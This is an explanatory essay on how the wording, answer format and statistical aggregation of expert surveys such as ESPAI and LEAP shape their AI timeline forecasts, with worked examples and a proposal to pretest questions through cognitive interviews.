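The 2023 survey allows a rough comparison between a research task and a research job. One of its narrow tasks was to take a one-sentence research question in machine learning, run a study and write a paper good enough for a leading conference, with no further human input. Respondents gave this an even chance within 19 years. They gave a later date for the job of AI researcher than for any of the 39 narrow tasks, including solving a famous open problem in mathematics. The paper and job questions both make people think of a specific, difficult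 kind of research, so thinking of a hard case doesn't by itself produce a very late date.

The comparison is loose, as writing papers is only part of a researcher's job. The standards also differ, because the paper only has to be good enough to be accepted, while a machine that replaces researchers has to be better and cheaper than they are. Grace similarly warned readers of the 2016 results not to conclude that AI research is harder than mathematical research, since the survey had asked about AI research as a job and mathematical research as a task.

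Hard cases and this fuller idea of an occupation explain the existing answers better than disruption, physical work or adoption do. The two may well work together, since giving dates for four jobs in a row encourages people to think about everything a job involves. Separating them would take an experiment that varied the lead-in questions and the word "occupation" independently.

### Which date to quote

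People who cite a date from the survey usually give only the one for HLMI. Adamczewski checked 20 articles that cited the 2024 preprint and found seven that gave at least one of the two dates. Six gave only HLMI and one gave both. This habit goes back at least to the previous round, when the announcement in *2022 ai expert survey results* led with 37 years until HLMI and described that figure, in brackets, as "biasedly not including data" from the FAOL questions.

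Adamczewski proposes treating the two questions as different wordings of the same one and pooling the answers with equal weight. Together with a different way of averaging, this gives a 50% date of 2073. He argues that readers will remember one number whatever the researchers do, and that offering two lets people pick the one they like.

He is right about what readers do, but the case for pooling depends on why the dates differ. A date in between is a sensible compromise if both groups were dating the same event and the questions pushed their answers in opposite directions. But if FAOL respondents were dating something harder, 2073 is not a forecast of either event. The late dates for AI researchers make that a serious possibility, so until somebody finds out, it seems better to quote both dates with their definitions.

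## How the form of the answer changes the date

ESPAI's date for HLMI also depends on how respondents had to write their answers, so a date quoted with only its definition is incomplete. In 2023, the 50% year was 17 years away among people who gave years for fixed probabilities and 34 years away among people who gave probabilities for fixed years. AI Impacts assigned the formats at random, and both groups read the same definition. Gaps like this arise when people turn a belief into numbers, and they are easy to mistake for differences in how people understand the question.

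### Two forms for one belief

A forecaster with consistent beliefs would give matching answers on both forms. The computer-vision researcher who wrote 20 years beside 50% should, on the other form, write 50% beside 20 years. In their paper on the 2016 round, Grace and colleagues call the formats "logically equivalent" except that they sample different points on the same curve. But the formats gave different results on every forecasting question, as they had in pilot studies.

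The difference appears in the raw answers, before anyone fits a curve. In the 2023 data that Adamczewski reanalysed, respondents given fixed probabilities gave a median of 20 years for a 50% chance of HLMI. Those given fixed years gave a median chance of only 30% at 20 years, and the median reached 50% at 40 years.

Less ambitious milestones show the same pattern. For automating the job of retail salesperson, the median answer on the fixed-years form was a 50% chance within 20 years. On the fixed-probabilities form, about 85% of the answers reached a 50% chance in less than 20 years.

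Fixed probabilities also produced shorter timelines in other rounds and surveys. In the 2016 data, they made HLMI timelines about 29% shorter, after adjusting for factors such as where respondents had studied. Zhang and colleagues report that timelines were 57% shorter in their 2019 survey, but they seem to have misread their regression. The coefficient is −0.57 on the logarithm of the number of years, and e^(−0.57) is about 0.57, so the timelines were 57% as long, or 43% shorter. They also warn that no result in that regression would remain statistically significant after correcting for the number of comparisons they made. This is less of a concern for the format effect than for the other results, because the format effect also appeared in all three published ESPAI rounds.

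### Why the formats might differ

Nobody has established the cause, but the years printed on the form may act as hints. A respondent who sees 10, 20 and 40 years may assume that these are sensible dates for the milestone and spread her probabilities across them. She may even use them to work out what the question means, reasoning that a survey wouldn't ask about the next 10 years if HLMI were something very remote.

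If people's answers shift towards the years printed on the form, fixed years should produce later dates for near milestones and earlier dates for distant ones. The retail salesperson answers fit the first prediction. The second can be checked with full automation of labor (FAOL), which most people date well beyond the years on the form. In 2023, the median respondent with fixed probabilities gave FAOL a 10% chance within 40 years. With fixed years, the median chance didn't reach 10% until 50 years. So fixed years produced a later date even for FAOL, though only by a quarter. For HLMI, they doubled the time to a 10% chance, from 5 years to 10. The printed years may therefore play a part, but something else must be making the fixed-years dates later.

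People may start from a low number and not move far enough from it. When the probabilities are fixed and people choose a year, they would start from today and stop too soon, which gives an early date. When the years are fixed and people choose a probability, they would start from zero and stop too soon, which gives a low probability and so a late date. This would produce the earlier dates seen with the fixed-probabilities form, whether the milestone is near or distant, but it is only a guess. The fixed-probabilities form also presupposes that the milestone will become 90% likely at some point, which may encourage people who doubt that to name a year anyway.

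Because of an old mistake, the last date on the HLMI form was 40 years away, instead of 50 as for the other questions. If respondents take the last date on a form as a sign of what counts as the distant future, the mistake could have affected their HLMI answers. The existing data can't show whether it did, because the questions differ in too many other ways.

Researchers also don't know which format is more accurate, so ESPAI gives them equal weight. Zhang and colleagues ask for research on both the accuracy of the formats and the cause of the difference between them. The same choice comes up throughout forecasting. *The Psychometric Properties of Probability and Quantile Forecasts* (Zhu, Petrov and colleagues, 2024) describes it as asking for either probabilities or quantiles, the values that correspond to given probabilities. One way to test accuracy is to use ESPAI's narrower tasks, which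 respondents dated in both formats, and score the answers as the dates pass. But if AI progress turns out faster than nearly everyone expected, the fixed-probabilities format will score better just because its dates are earlier.

### Telling a format effect from a difference in meaning

The simplest way to check whether a gap between answers comes from the answer format is to compare answers given in the same format. If the gap disappears, it probably had little to do with what the experts meant. The gap between tasks and occupations passes this check because it is large in both formats.

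The form of the answer matters most when comparing surveys. According to Grace and colleagues' paper on the 2016 round, the surveys of HLMI that came shortly before ESPAI used fixed probabilities. The 2023 ESPAI date to compare with theirs is therefore 2040, not the published 2047. Someone who used 2047 could easily, and wrongly, attribute the extra seven years to ESPAI's stricter definition.

Some respondents also misunderstand the form. In 2023, 196 people, about 7% of the total, gave at least one set of probabilities that fell as the years passed, although an event cannot be less likely to have happened by a later date than by an earlier one. AI Impacts removed those answers. Other people entered a calendar year, such as 2033, instead of a number of years, and the analysts subtracted 2023.

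Seven of the 196 had also given probabilities that added up to 100%, which suggests they were dividing 100% among separate periods. The analysts removed those answers too, but they only looked for this among people who had given falling probabilities somewhere. Someone who consistently wrote shares such as 10%, 30% and 60% would have passed every check. The analysts would have recorded a 60% chance of HLMI within 40 years when she meant that it was certain. Such errors make the fixed-years dates later, but they probably explain little of the gap, since the analysts found only seven cases.

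### Turning three people's answers into one date

The analysts' own choices come next. Suppose that only three people answer the HLMI question. Ana is the computer-vision researcher, and Ben has the same form. Chloe has the fixed-years form and is sceptical. (Her 10% within 40 years was around the 15th percentile in 2023.)

| Respondent | First answer | Second answer | Third answer |
|---|---|---|---|
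| Ana | 10% in 5 years | 50% in 20 years | 90% in 60 years |
| Ben | 10% in 10 years | 50% in 30 years | 90% in 70 years |
| Chloe | 1% in 10 years | 3% in 20 years | 10% in 40 years |

A gamma curve gives the probability that the milestone has arrived by year t as

F(t) = (1/Γ(k)) ∫ x^(k−1) e^(−x) dx, with x running from 0 to t/θ.

Here k sets the shape of the curve, θ stretches it along the time axis, and Γ(k) is a constant that makes the curve level off at 100%. For Ana, the analysts look for the k and θ that make this sum of squared errors as small as possible:

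[F(5) − 0.1]² + [F(20) − 0.5]² + [F(60) − 0.9]²

The best fit is roughly k = 1.4 and θ = 19 years. This curve gives 11%, 49% and 92%, which are close to her answers but not identical, because two parameters can't generally match three answers exactly.

The choice of curve can change one person's date by decades. Chloe's gamma curve reaches 50% after about 130 years. A log-normal curve, another standard shape for waiting times, fits her three answers just as well but reaches 50% after about 190 years. She said nothing about dates beyond 40 years, so the 60-year difference comes entirely from the analyst's choice of curve.

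The group's date is much less sensitive. The next table shows when the combined forecast for all three people reaches 50%.

| Curve fitted to each person | How the curves are combined | Years until 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Gamma | Mean probability in each year | 39 |
| Log-normal | Mean probability in each year | 38 |
| Straight lines between the answers | Mean probability in each year | 44 |
| Gamma | Median probability in each year | 30 |
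| Gamma | Median k and median θ | 31 |

The first row uses ESPAI's method. Switching to a log-normal curve moves the date by less than a year, because Chloe's chance is close to 10% at around 39 years under either curve. Using straight lines moves it by five years, but they are crude, because few people would expect the probability to change pace suddenly at exactly the dates they wrote down.

Switching from the mean to the median makes the date nine years earlier. With the mean, Chloe's low probability lowers the average, and the other two have to average about 70% to make up for it. With the median, only Ben's curve counts because it is the middle one, and Chloe could have written 0% throughout without changing the result. If two of the three had been as sceptical as Chloe, the median would have been much later than the mean.

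Zhang and colleagues used the rule in the last row for their 2019 survey, partly because of evidence that it gives more accurate forecasts. It produced a steeper curve than the mean but almost the same 50% year. They point out that a gamma curve always rises to 100% eventually, even for respondents who think HLMI may never arrive, and that this may partly explain the steepness.

### What the 2024 reanalysis found

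Adamczewski's reanalysis of the 2023 answers, published in December by AI Impacts (2024), tests the same choices on the real data. It too finds that the choice of curve matters much less than the method of combining people's answers.

Many individual fits were poor. In the worst 15% or so, the gamma curve tended to match two of a respondent's three answers but not the third. One person gave a milestone a 90% chance within 150 years, but the chance on the fitted curve was 99.98%, which cut the chance of a longer wait from one in ten to one in 5,000. Adamczewski blames squared errors, which count a miss of five percentage points the same at 50% and at 99%, although near 99% it is a far larger change in the odds. He tried a measure of error that penalises such misses more heavily, as well as more flexible curves that pass through all three answers exactly.

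Neither made much difference to the combined forecast. Adamczewski says he doesn't fully understand why, but suggests that most of the original fits were good enough. Another probable reason is that, in his examples of bad fits to fixed-probabilities answers, the badly matched answer was always the one for 10% or 90%, not 50%.

Using the median instead of the mean had a large effect. For both HLMI and FAOL, the median forecast gives a lower probability than the mean in the early years and a higher one later, so it implies a more sudden arrival. Adamczewski prefers the median, but has "very low" confidence that it is an improvement. He chose it for convenience, because it gives the same result whether taken over the probabilities in each year or over the years at each probability.

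His headline forecast also pools the questions about tasks and occupations, which changes the date for a different reason.

| Forecast | 20% | 50% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI, gamma curves, mean | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
| FAOL, gamma curves, mean | 2051 | 2110 | 2843 |
| Both pooled, flexible curves, median | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 |

The pooled forecast reaches 80% seven years before the HLMI forecast, even though half its weight comes from the much later answers about occupations. Pooling alone couldn't have made the date earlier. The cause is the use of a median, which can reach 80% while a large minority of respondents are still near zero. A mean can't reach 80% until that minority's probabilities rise. The same minority explains the strangely late date of 2843 for FAOL.

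Earlier analyses pooled the two answer formats, and Adamczewski argues that anyone who objects to pooling tasks and occupations should object to this too. But people who got different formats were at least dating the same defined event, so their answers are imperfect measurements of the same thing.

He also recommends showing how widely experts disagree. The narrow band around the curve in the published charts covers only the uncertainty in the average from the limited sample. A band containing 95% of individual forecasts would fill almost the whole chart. In his pooled forecast, a quarter of respondents gave less than a 1% chance by 2048 and another quarter gave more than 60%. He adds that some of this spread comes from the wording and format, so a purist might say expert opinion is unstable rather than divided.

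### The "1 in X" experiment

The largest known effect of an answer format comes from a question about human extinction. *Forecasting Existential Risks* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2023) describes it in a report on a 2022 forecasting tournament. The respondents were college graduates from the general public, not the tournament's experts and superforecasters. Those asked in the usual way gave a median probability of 5%. Others first saw the odds of some unlikely events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of dying from lightning, and then completed the phrase "1 in X". Their median was about 1 in 15 million, so the first group's median was about 750,000 times higher.

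The experiment changed two things at once. The examples may have reminded people how small a probability can be, or the "1 in X" format may have led them to write large numbers. A commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* (2023) suggested separating these effects by giving some people unlikely examples as percentages and others fairly likely examples as odds.

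If AI researchers are equally sensitive, an answer of 5% in ESPAI might mean a probability close to zero. Katja Grace replies to this worry in the AI Impacts *FAQ*. She argues first that someone who believes the chance is 0.0001%, but feels obliged to write a whole number, would probably write 0% or 1% rather than 5%. She also argues that many respondents gave extinction a 10% chance or more, and it would be odd if all of these answers were confused attempts to express tiny probabilities.

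Grace also argues that people who have thought more about the subject have presumably come across other unlikely events, so if such reminders reliably lowered estimates, these people should give lower probabilities than everyone else. In 2023 their median for extinction or a similar catastrophe was 9%, compared with 5% for people who had thought little about the subject. Finally, she notes that the effect is extreme, that as far as she knows researchers have observed it only once, and that the lower answers are not necessarily more reliable.

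The last point seems right. A list of rare accidents could lower an estimate just as a percentage scale could raise it, and the experiment can't show which answer is closer to the truth. The argument about whole numbers is weaker, because it assumes that the respondent already has a number in mind. Somebody who only feels that extinction is "very unlikely" has no number to round, so she has to find one that fits the phrase, and 5% fits it well on a percentage scale. The comparison with people who have thought more is also open to doubt, because people who are already worried probably think about the subject more, as Grace and colleagues acknowledge in their preprint.

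There is some evidence that AI researchers are less sensitive than the public to the format of the answer. In the 2016 round of ESPAI, the median chance of FAOL within 20 years was 0.01%, so at least some researchers will write a small fraction of a percent when they mean it. An employee of the Forecasting Research Institute, commenting in a personal capacity, also expected a weaker effect among the tournament's experts, most of whom already had carefully thought-out views. Another commenter replied that a weaker effect could still be enormous. A change of format that lowered experts' answers by a factor of 10,000, instead of nearly a million, would still change the estimates drastically. Settling this would require repeating the experiment on AI researchers.

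The effect should matter much less for timelines, mainly because ESPAI combines the answers with an ordinary mean. If one person answers 1% and another answers 10%, the mean is 5.5%. If the first person answers 0.1% instead, the mean only falls to 5.05%. Some forecasters prefer the geometric mean of the odds, which gives 3.2% in the first case and 1.0% in the second. Adamczewski couldn't use this method on the ESPAI data without first capping the extreme answers, because a single forecast of zero makes the whole average zero. With the ordinary mean, errors in even the very low FAOL answers change the average fairly little. In 2023, half the people with the fixed-years form gave FAOL a chance of 2% or less within 20 years. If all of them had meant zero, the average of 12.3% would fall by only about one percentage point.

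## Questions that ask experts to predict a panel's verdict

ESPAI's two answer formats asked about the same event, but a question in LEAP's first wave, in the summer of 2025, was easy to mistake for a question about a different event. It asked panelists to predict how a panel of experts would vote in 2030 on how fast AI had progressed by then, but it looked like a question about the progress itself. The write-up of the results confused the two, and so did at least one forecaster.

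### The question and how the answers were reported

LEAP described three ways AI might have developed by the end of 2030. In the slow scenario, AI is a capable assistant that can do about half of the freelance programming jobs that take an experienced person eight hours. In the moderate scenario, it can do almost all such jobs of up to five days, and robotaxis can go anywhere a human driver can. In the rapid scenario, no freelance programmer can outperform AI, a single system can write a novel worthy of a Pulitzer Prize, and robots can fix the plumbing in any home. LEAP asked panelists to consider capabilities rather than adoption. A capability counted only if AI had it reliably and at no more than the cost of a human professional.

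LEAP then asked experts "what percent of LEAP panelists" would, at the end of 2030, choose each scenario as the best match for AI's progress. The experts' average answers were 23% for rapid and 28% for slow, which leaves 49% for moderate.

The report that Murphy and colleagues released in November 2025 described the 23% in several ways. The main text reported that the average expert saw a 23% chance that the world would most closely resemble the rapid scenario, while a footnote explained that participants had given the probability that panelists would choose that scenario. The question's actual wording was in an appendix. Readers picked up the simplest version, and Gizmodo's *Big Tech Says Superintelligent AI Is in Sight. The Average Expert Disagrees* presented the result as the odds experts gave the tech leaders' timeline.

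### One expert, three answers

The blogger titotal explains in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey of AI experts* (2025) that the survey's report treated three different questions as one: how likely rapid progress is, how likely the panel is to choose "rapid", and what share of the panel will choose it.

Suppose an expert thinks rapid progress is 23% likely. She expects 90% of panelists to say "rapid" if it happens and 20% to say so if it doesn't, because some people are easily impressed. Her answers should be as follows.

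| Question | Her answer |
|---|---|
| How likely is rapid progress? | 23% |
| How likely is "rapid" to get the most votes? | 23% |
| What share of the panel will choose "rapid"? | 36% on average, but 20% is the likeliest result |

The middle answer is 23% because she is sure how the vote will go in each case. "Rapid" wins with 90% of the votes and loses with 20%, since one of the other two scenarios must then get at least 40%. If she were less sure of the panel, this answer would change too. For example, if she thought the panel had a one-in-ten chance of reaching the wrong verdict in either case, her answer should be 0.23 × 0.9 + 0.77 × 0.1, or about 28%.

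The expected share is 0.23 × 90% + 0.77 × 20% = 36.1%. (titotal's post gives 35%, using head-counts that don't quite match these percentages.) But she expects the vote to be either 90% or 20%, with 20% much more likely, rather than 36%. Which number she should write down depends on how LEAP will score her answer.

If the penalty is the square of the error, her expected penalty for answering a% is

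0.23 × (90 − a)² + 0.77 × (20 − a)²

which is smallest at a = 36.1. If the penalty is just the size of the error, it is

0.23 × |90 − a| + 0.77 × |20 − a|

Each point she adds above 20 then gains her 0.23 on average and loses her 0.77, so her best answer is 20%. It would still be 20% if she thought rapid progress was 5% or 45% likely, so her answer under this rule would reveal very little about what she believes.

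LEAP scores estimates of this kind by squaring the errors, so 36% is the right answer for her. Few panelists are likely to have worked this out. They spent a median of 44 minutes on each survey, answering five or six questions and explaining their answers in writing.

### What the 23% could mean

The published 23% equals the experts' average probability of rapid progress if they all expected the panel to be unanimous and correct, and all answered with the share they expected on average. Yarrow Bouchard (2025), in *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute’s “Longitudinal Expert AI Panel” survey*, shows how unnatural it is to answer this way, using the example of a question about what percentage of volcanologists will say in 2050 that Iceland's Eyjafjallajökull has erupted again. The volcanologists will all agree, so someone who thinks an eruption is 51% likely might answer 100%,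 and someone who thinks it is 49% likely might answer 0%. If answers are scored by squared error, the best answers are 51% and 49%, but people can't learn that from the question's wording.

Other expectations about the panel imply different beliefs about AI. R is the share of the panel expected to say "rapid" if progress is rapid, and N is the share expected to say it if progress is not. If p is the probability of rapid progress, the overall expected share is N + (R − N) × p. Setting this to 23% and solving for p gives the last column.

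| Say "rapid" if it happens (R) | Say "rapid" if it doesn't (N) | Implied chance of rapid progress (p) |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 23% |
| 90% | 0% | 26% |
| 90% | 10% | 16% |
| 90% | 20% | 4% |

The last row is probably too extreme. A quarter of the experts answered 10% or less, which is inconsistent with expecting at least 20% of the panel to say "rapid" whatever happened. These experts must have trusted the panel more, or they were giving their own probability of rapid progress.

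### Signs that people misread the question

David Mathers, a superforecaster who took part in the survey, had told Bouchard that the 23% was a reason to revise her own view of AI. He then admitted in the comments on her post that he had misread the question. He had thought it was about the chance that a scenario would get the most votes, when it was about the percentage of panelists who would choose that scenario. He largely withdrew his argument and called his mistake decent evidence that the question was too confusing to be useful.

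The question's length probably made it easier to misread. It runs to about three and a half pages, mostly scenarios, and titotal points out that it doesn't end with a reminder of what panelists have to predict. One instruction also seems to contradict the opening. After acknowledging that people may see slow progress in some areas and fast progress in others, LEAP asks panelists to select the scenario that "best represents your views". Anyone who took this literally would have given their own opinion about AI instead of predicting a vote.

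The written explanations suggest that some panelists forecast AI's progress itself instead of the panel's verdict. Of the eight examples that Murphy and colleagues print for this question, only one clearly discusses how people will judge AI's progress. That expert expected opinion to stay divided, because systems that do very well at some tasks would still fail at closely related ones. Another expert gave a 35% chance of AGI by the end of 2030, and defined AGI as the ability to automate all remote work at a cost comparable to hiring a person. That figure is a probability rather than a share of votes, and it is for a different milestone, because remote work excludes physical jobs such as plumbing. But these are selected examples, and an expert who wrote only about AI may still have considered how the panel would vote when choosing a number.

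Panelists have also misread a much shorter question. In the third wave, LEAP asked what percentage of their lesson time American schoolchildren would spend using AI tutoring or teaching tools. Murphy and colleagues left the answers out of their analysis because of "substantial misinterpretation", saying that forecasters had understood the question in opposing ways. They say their questions go through extensive vetting, so vetting doesn't guarantee that experts will understand even a single sentence as intended.

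Nobody has counted how many panelists answered each version of the scenario question, so the 23% cannot be converted into a probability of rapid progress.

### Why the institute asked it this way

The Forecasting Research Institute wants to find out which groups forecast well, so it needs questions it can score. In 2030 people may disagree about which scenario has come true, and a vote would decide which one counts for scoring. Connacher Murphy, the report's first author, added in reply to Bouchard that the vote makes it possible to reward accurate answers, and that the method relies on the wisdom of crowds.

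Ezra Karger, another of the report's authors, argued to titotal that the group is also more trustworthy than any one member. His example is Bob, a stubborn man who will call progress rapid whatever happens. Bob's prediction of what his peers will say may be useful even though his own verdict is worthless. A commenter on titotal's post added that respondents may be more candid when they are asked about other people and don't have to state their own opinion.

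titotal accepts the case for some questions that LEAP can score, but doubts that a single answer can separate Bob's view of AI from his view of the panel. An answer of 50% could come from someone who is torn about AI and trusts the panel completely. It could also come from someone with firm views about AI who expects half the panel to say "rapid" regardless. This seems decisive if the aim is to learn what experts believe about AI, though not if the aim is to score them.

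Forecasters also have to guess who will be on the panel. LEAP is a three-year project that began in 2025, so the people who vote in December 2030 may not be the ones who made the forecasts. Murphy and colleagues told panelists that they would recruit a similar group if necessary. They also said that computer scientists made up 40% of the panel, but the figure in their report is 22%.

By 2 December 2025, the institute had corrected the report and its online announcement. The corrected text says that the average expert thinks 23% of panelists will choose the rapid scenario. Karger still objected to calling the error important, because the report has five main findings, each supported by several pieces of evidence. That is a fair defence of the report, since this was one of its 18 questions. But titotal replies that only a few of the 18 were about AI progress in general, and that this one came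 closest to what most readers want to know.

titotal would replace it with three questions:

- What is the chance that progress will be slow, moderate or rapid?
- What is the chance that each of these will be the panel's most common answer?
- If progress is rapid in your own estimation, what percentage of the panel will agree? (The same question would follow for the other scenarios.)

The expert in the example would answer 23%, 23% and 90% for "rapid". Seeing the questions side by side should also make it harder to mistake one for another. titotal says that LEAP could score both questions about the panel, but the last one depends on what the respondent thinks of AI's progress in 2030, so LEAP would have to find the same people again and ask them. The extra questions take time, and Murphy warns that longer surveys lower the quality of answers. If a survey has room for only two, the first two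 seem the best choice, because one records what the expert believes and LEAP can score the other with a single vote.

### Panel verdicts in two 2026 surveys

Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, put almost the same three scenarios to 69 economists and to groups of AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public. The survey ran from October 2025 to February 2026, so it began before the criticism of LEAP. Their paper, published in March, again describes the question inconsistently. According to the introduction, respondents gave their own probability that the world would end up in each scenario, but a little later the paper describes them as selecting the one that best represents their views. According to the results section, they judged which scenario a panel of experts would consider the best match.

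The results appear as plain probabilities of each scenario, with economists giving an average of 38.6% to slow, 47.4% to moderate and 14.0% to rapid. If the description in the results section is right, these are probabilities of a panel's verdict, which are the same as probabilities of the scenarios for a respondent who trusts the panel completely. The wording still improves on LEAP's because it asks respondents for the chance of one event rather than the size of a vote.

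When experts allow for the panel making mistakes, their answers are closer together than their opinions. If two economists think rapid progress is 5% and 60% likely, and both expect the panel to be wrong one time in ten, their chances of a "rapid" verdict are 14% and 58%. The gap between them shrinks from 55 percentage points to 44. Karger and colleagues conclude that experts disagree less about the pace of AI progress than about what highly capable AI would do to the economy. The wording favours that conclusion if respondents allowed for the panel's mistakes, but makes no difference if they ignored the panel and gave their own beliefs.

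LEAP's 2026 AGI question again relies on a panel, with experts forecasting when most panelists will agree that AGI exists. The question concerns a single event, so it avoids the confusion between a chance and a share of votes. But an expert who expects AGI in 2040 and ten more years of argument before most panelists accept it should give the same answer, 2050, as an expert who expects AGI in 2050 and instant agreement. LEAP's detailed definition should shorten any argument, though panelists could still disagree. The Forecasting Research Institute headed this result "Most experts expect “AGI” before 2100", which again leaves out the panel.

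### Whether "slow" was slow

Bouchard originally objected to the scenarios, not the vote. Panelists had only three to choose from, and she considers even the slow one extremely ambitious, describing it as "either nearly AGI or AGI outright". In a comment on titotal's post, she put the chance of such capabilities by the end of 2030 at well under 1 in 1,000. She worries that calling this scenario "slow" led panelists to expect more progress than they otherwise would have.

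Her main evidence is about household robots. In the slow scenario, robots can make coffee and load a dishwasher in some modern homes. Forecasters on Metaculus didn't expect a reliable general household robot until mid-2032, and a Morgan Stanley analyst known for his optimism thought general-purpose humanoids for household chores needed about another decade of technical progress. Both forecasts are for something harder, though, because the robots in the slow scenario may be slower than people, need a consistent environment and have occasional human help.

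The software part of the slow scenario looks much less ambitious now. By May 2026, the best model on METR's benchmark already succeeded at three-hour tasks 80% of the time, and the scenario requires success on only about half of eight-hour jobs by the end of 2030.

Murphy replied to Bouchard that panelists only had to choose the best match, so a world with less progress than the slow scenario would still count as slow. Panelists would then know how to vote in such a world, but the results are harder to interpret, because the 28% for "slow" covers both a complete standstill and a world with working kitchen robots, and nobody can tell how much of it the experts assigned to each.

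Benjamin Tereick, who had recommended a large grant to the institute, thought most of the slow scenario was close to what AI could already do in 2025. He also argued that the low figure for "slow" showed that most panelists didn't find that scenario wildly ambitious. Bouchard answered that a high figure could equally have been taken as proof that panelists had seen past the framing. She is right that asking only one version of a question can't show how its wording affected the answers. Murphy said that LEAP was including tests of framing and that results would follow.

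The exchange also showed how differently people can read the same description. Bouchard thought the slow scenario described something close to AGI, while Murphy reported that some panelists believed AI had already reached that scenario. One printed explanation even describes the moderate scenario as achievable "today" if existing technology is properly integrated. Bouchard suggests several reasons for such differences. Readers may count a novel as written once the text exists, or only if it is good enough that people would want to read it. They may take "can do" to mean succeeding most of the time or succeeding as reliably as a person. They may also read a list of five abilities as everything the AI can do or as a sample from thousands.

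These differences still matter when experts aren't predicting a vote. In LEAP's ninth wave, described in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), experts made other forecasts conditional on the slow and rapid scenarios. The median expert gave a 2% chance of an AI catastrophe killing more than a tenth of humanity by 2100 if progress to 2030 is slow, and 10% if it is rapid. An expert who takes "slow" to mean near-AGI is estimating the risk in a very different world from one who takes it to mean the AI of 2025.

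Bouchard found the panelists' written explanations more informative than their numbers. She thinks long, open-ended interviews with experts would provide the most valuable data, but concedes they would be very expensive and might not be feasible.

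## Interviewing experts while they answer

A short interview is enough to learn how someone understood one question, though Bouchard may be right that long, open-ended interviews with a whole panel of experts would cost too much. Since the 1980s, survey researchers have used cognitive interviews, in which a respondent answers a question and an interviewer finds out how they understood it and reached their answer. An interview about one timeline question should take about half an hour. AI Impacts paid respondents $50 for a survey of about 15 minutes, and paying experts at that rate for 30 half-hour interviews would cost $3,000. Researchers would also need time to hold and analyse the interviews.

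*Cognitive Interviewing*, a training guide by Willis (1999), gives the example of a respondent who is asked how often they talked to a doctor in the past 12 months. Thinking aloud, the respondent wonders whether to count a neighbour who is a doctor, the children's paediatrician and a chiropractor, and ends up unsure what to answer. On a form, this person would probably have written a number, and nobody would have known what it included. The phrase "every task" in ESPAI's definition of HLMI is at least as open to interpretation.

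### Thinking aloud and answering probes

In the strict think-aloud method, which the psychologists Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon developed, people say whatever passes through their minds as they work. The interviewer gives the initial instructions and afterwards only reminds people to keep talking, so the interviewer should have little effect on what they say (Garas, Blair and Conrad, 2003). According to Ericsson and Simon's theory, people can describe steps that they are consciously holding in mind, such as the moves a chess player is considering, but they can't describe how they remembered a fact and are bad at explaining why they prefer one thing to another.

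Willis relies mainly on probes, which are follow-up questions the interviewer asks after the respondent answers. Probes keep the conversation on topic, and most people find them easier than thinking aloud. When told to think aloud, many people just answer the question, and others digress. But thinking aloud can bring up things that no interviewer would have thought to ask about, and Willis finds it especially valuable with articulate people who know the subject well, which describes most AI researchers.

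A serious weakness of thinking aloud, for a timeline question, is that it can fail to reveal misunderstandings. Blair and Conrad (2011), in *Sample Size for Cognitive Interview Pretesting*, point out that someone who doesn't understand a question is likely to get stuck, which is easy to notice, while someone who misunderstands it carries on and answers. An expert who assumes that "every task" means work at a computer has no reason to mention robots, so an interviewer who only listens may hear a fluent answer and never learn of the assumption. It therefore seems best for the expert to think aloud until the answer is complete, and for the interviewer to ask probes afterward.

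### What each method finds

*Aspects of data quality in cognitive interviews* (Conrad and Blair, 2004) reports an experiment that is the closest thing to a direct comparison. Eight interviewers each held five interviews about a 49-question survey. Four had more than five years' experience and worked as they normally did, mixing planned and improvised probes. The other four, who were less experienced, asked people to think aloud and probed only after a sign of trouble, such as a long silence or a remark that the question was hard.

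The interviewers who probed freely reported 1.5 times as many problems as those whose probes were restricted. They may have found problems that the others missed, or reported some that weren't there. Conrad and Blair also had four other people go through all 40 interviews, and concluded that restricting the probes leads to fewer but more reliable reports of problems. The two groups of interviewers also differed in experience, so the differences between them may not be due to method alone. With either method, most of the problems were about comprehension. Across both groups, about four-fifths concerned the meaning of words or the logic of the question, and few concerned memory or arithmetic.

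The two researchers studied the subject again in a 2009 paper, which Conrad summarises in *Cognitive Interviewing*, a page about this line of research. When interviewers probed beyond what people had said, they tended to see problems that most judges did not. Judges agreed surprisingly little about individual problems, whichever way the interviewer had probed, but much more about which questions most needed repair.

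Other researchers have checked whether the problems found in interviews are real. In a test that Conrad and Blair describe, Willis and a colleague used interviews to predict how five questions would perform in field surveys. They were right about four and partly right about the fifth. In *Evaluating Survey Questions*, Yan, Kreuter and Tourangeau compared five ways of evaluating questions and often got different answers about which questions were best. But the results of cognitive interviews agreed considerably with statistical estimates of validity, which is how well a question measures what it is meant to. Most of this evidence comes from questions about people's lives and opinions, so it is less certain how well cognitive interviews work for forecasts.

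### Recruiting and preparing

Interviewees should be people who could have received the survey. For ESPAI, that means researchers who recently published at one of its six venues. Willis recruits for variety, not at random, and here interviewees should vary in what they might picture when they read "every task". A roboticist may include physical work automatically, while someone who works on language models may not. It also makes sense to include people from companies and universities, and from different parts of the world. Only a few interviewees should be people who write about AI timelines, because they already have an estimate and a definition ready. Students are easier to find and can show where a sentence is confusing, but not what an established researcher draws on when answering.

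Willis recommends paying more than a token amount, so that the volunteers aren't just people who find the topic interesting. For the same reason, the invitation should be as vague as ESPAI's was. Interviews can be done by phone, but meeting in person lets the interviewer see puzzled looks. A video call with a shared screen is a reasonable compromise and also records any numbers the expert types and then changes.

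Willis suggests having three interviewers conduct three interviews each, rather than one person conducting all nine, because they will notice different things. Experienced survey interviewers have to unlearn the habit of rewording a question until the respondent can answer it. Interviewers who know a lot about AI will follow the expert's reasoning more easily, but may be drawn into discussing it.

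Before the first interview, the team should write down what the HLMI definition specifies and what it leaves open. The definition excludes adoption, so an expert who estimates when HLMI will be adopted has misread it. But it doesn't specify whether a single system must do everything, so picturing one system is an assumption rather than a mistake. The team should record both misreadings and assumptions.

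Then the expert needs some practice at thinking aloud. Willis asks people to picture their home and count its windows, saying what they see as they go. A script from DePaul University has them multiply 24 by 38 in their heads. The window exercise seems better for a timeline question, because that also requires the expert to picture something and describe it.

### A model script for the HLMI question

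The wording below is a suggestion, based on the methods above.

1. Introduce the interview: "We're testing a survey question, and we're not testing you. I didn't write it, so you won't hurt my feelings. I'm more interested in how you get to your answer than in the answer itself."
2. Practise with the windows.
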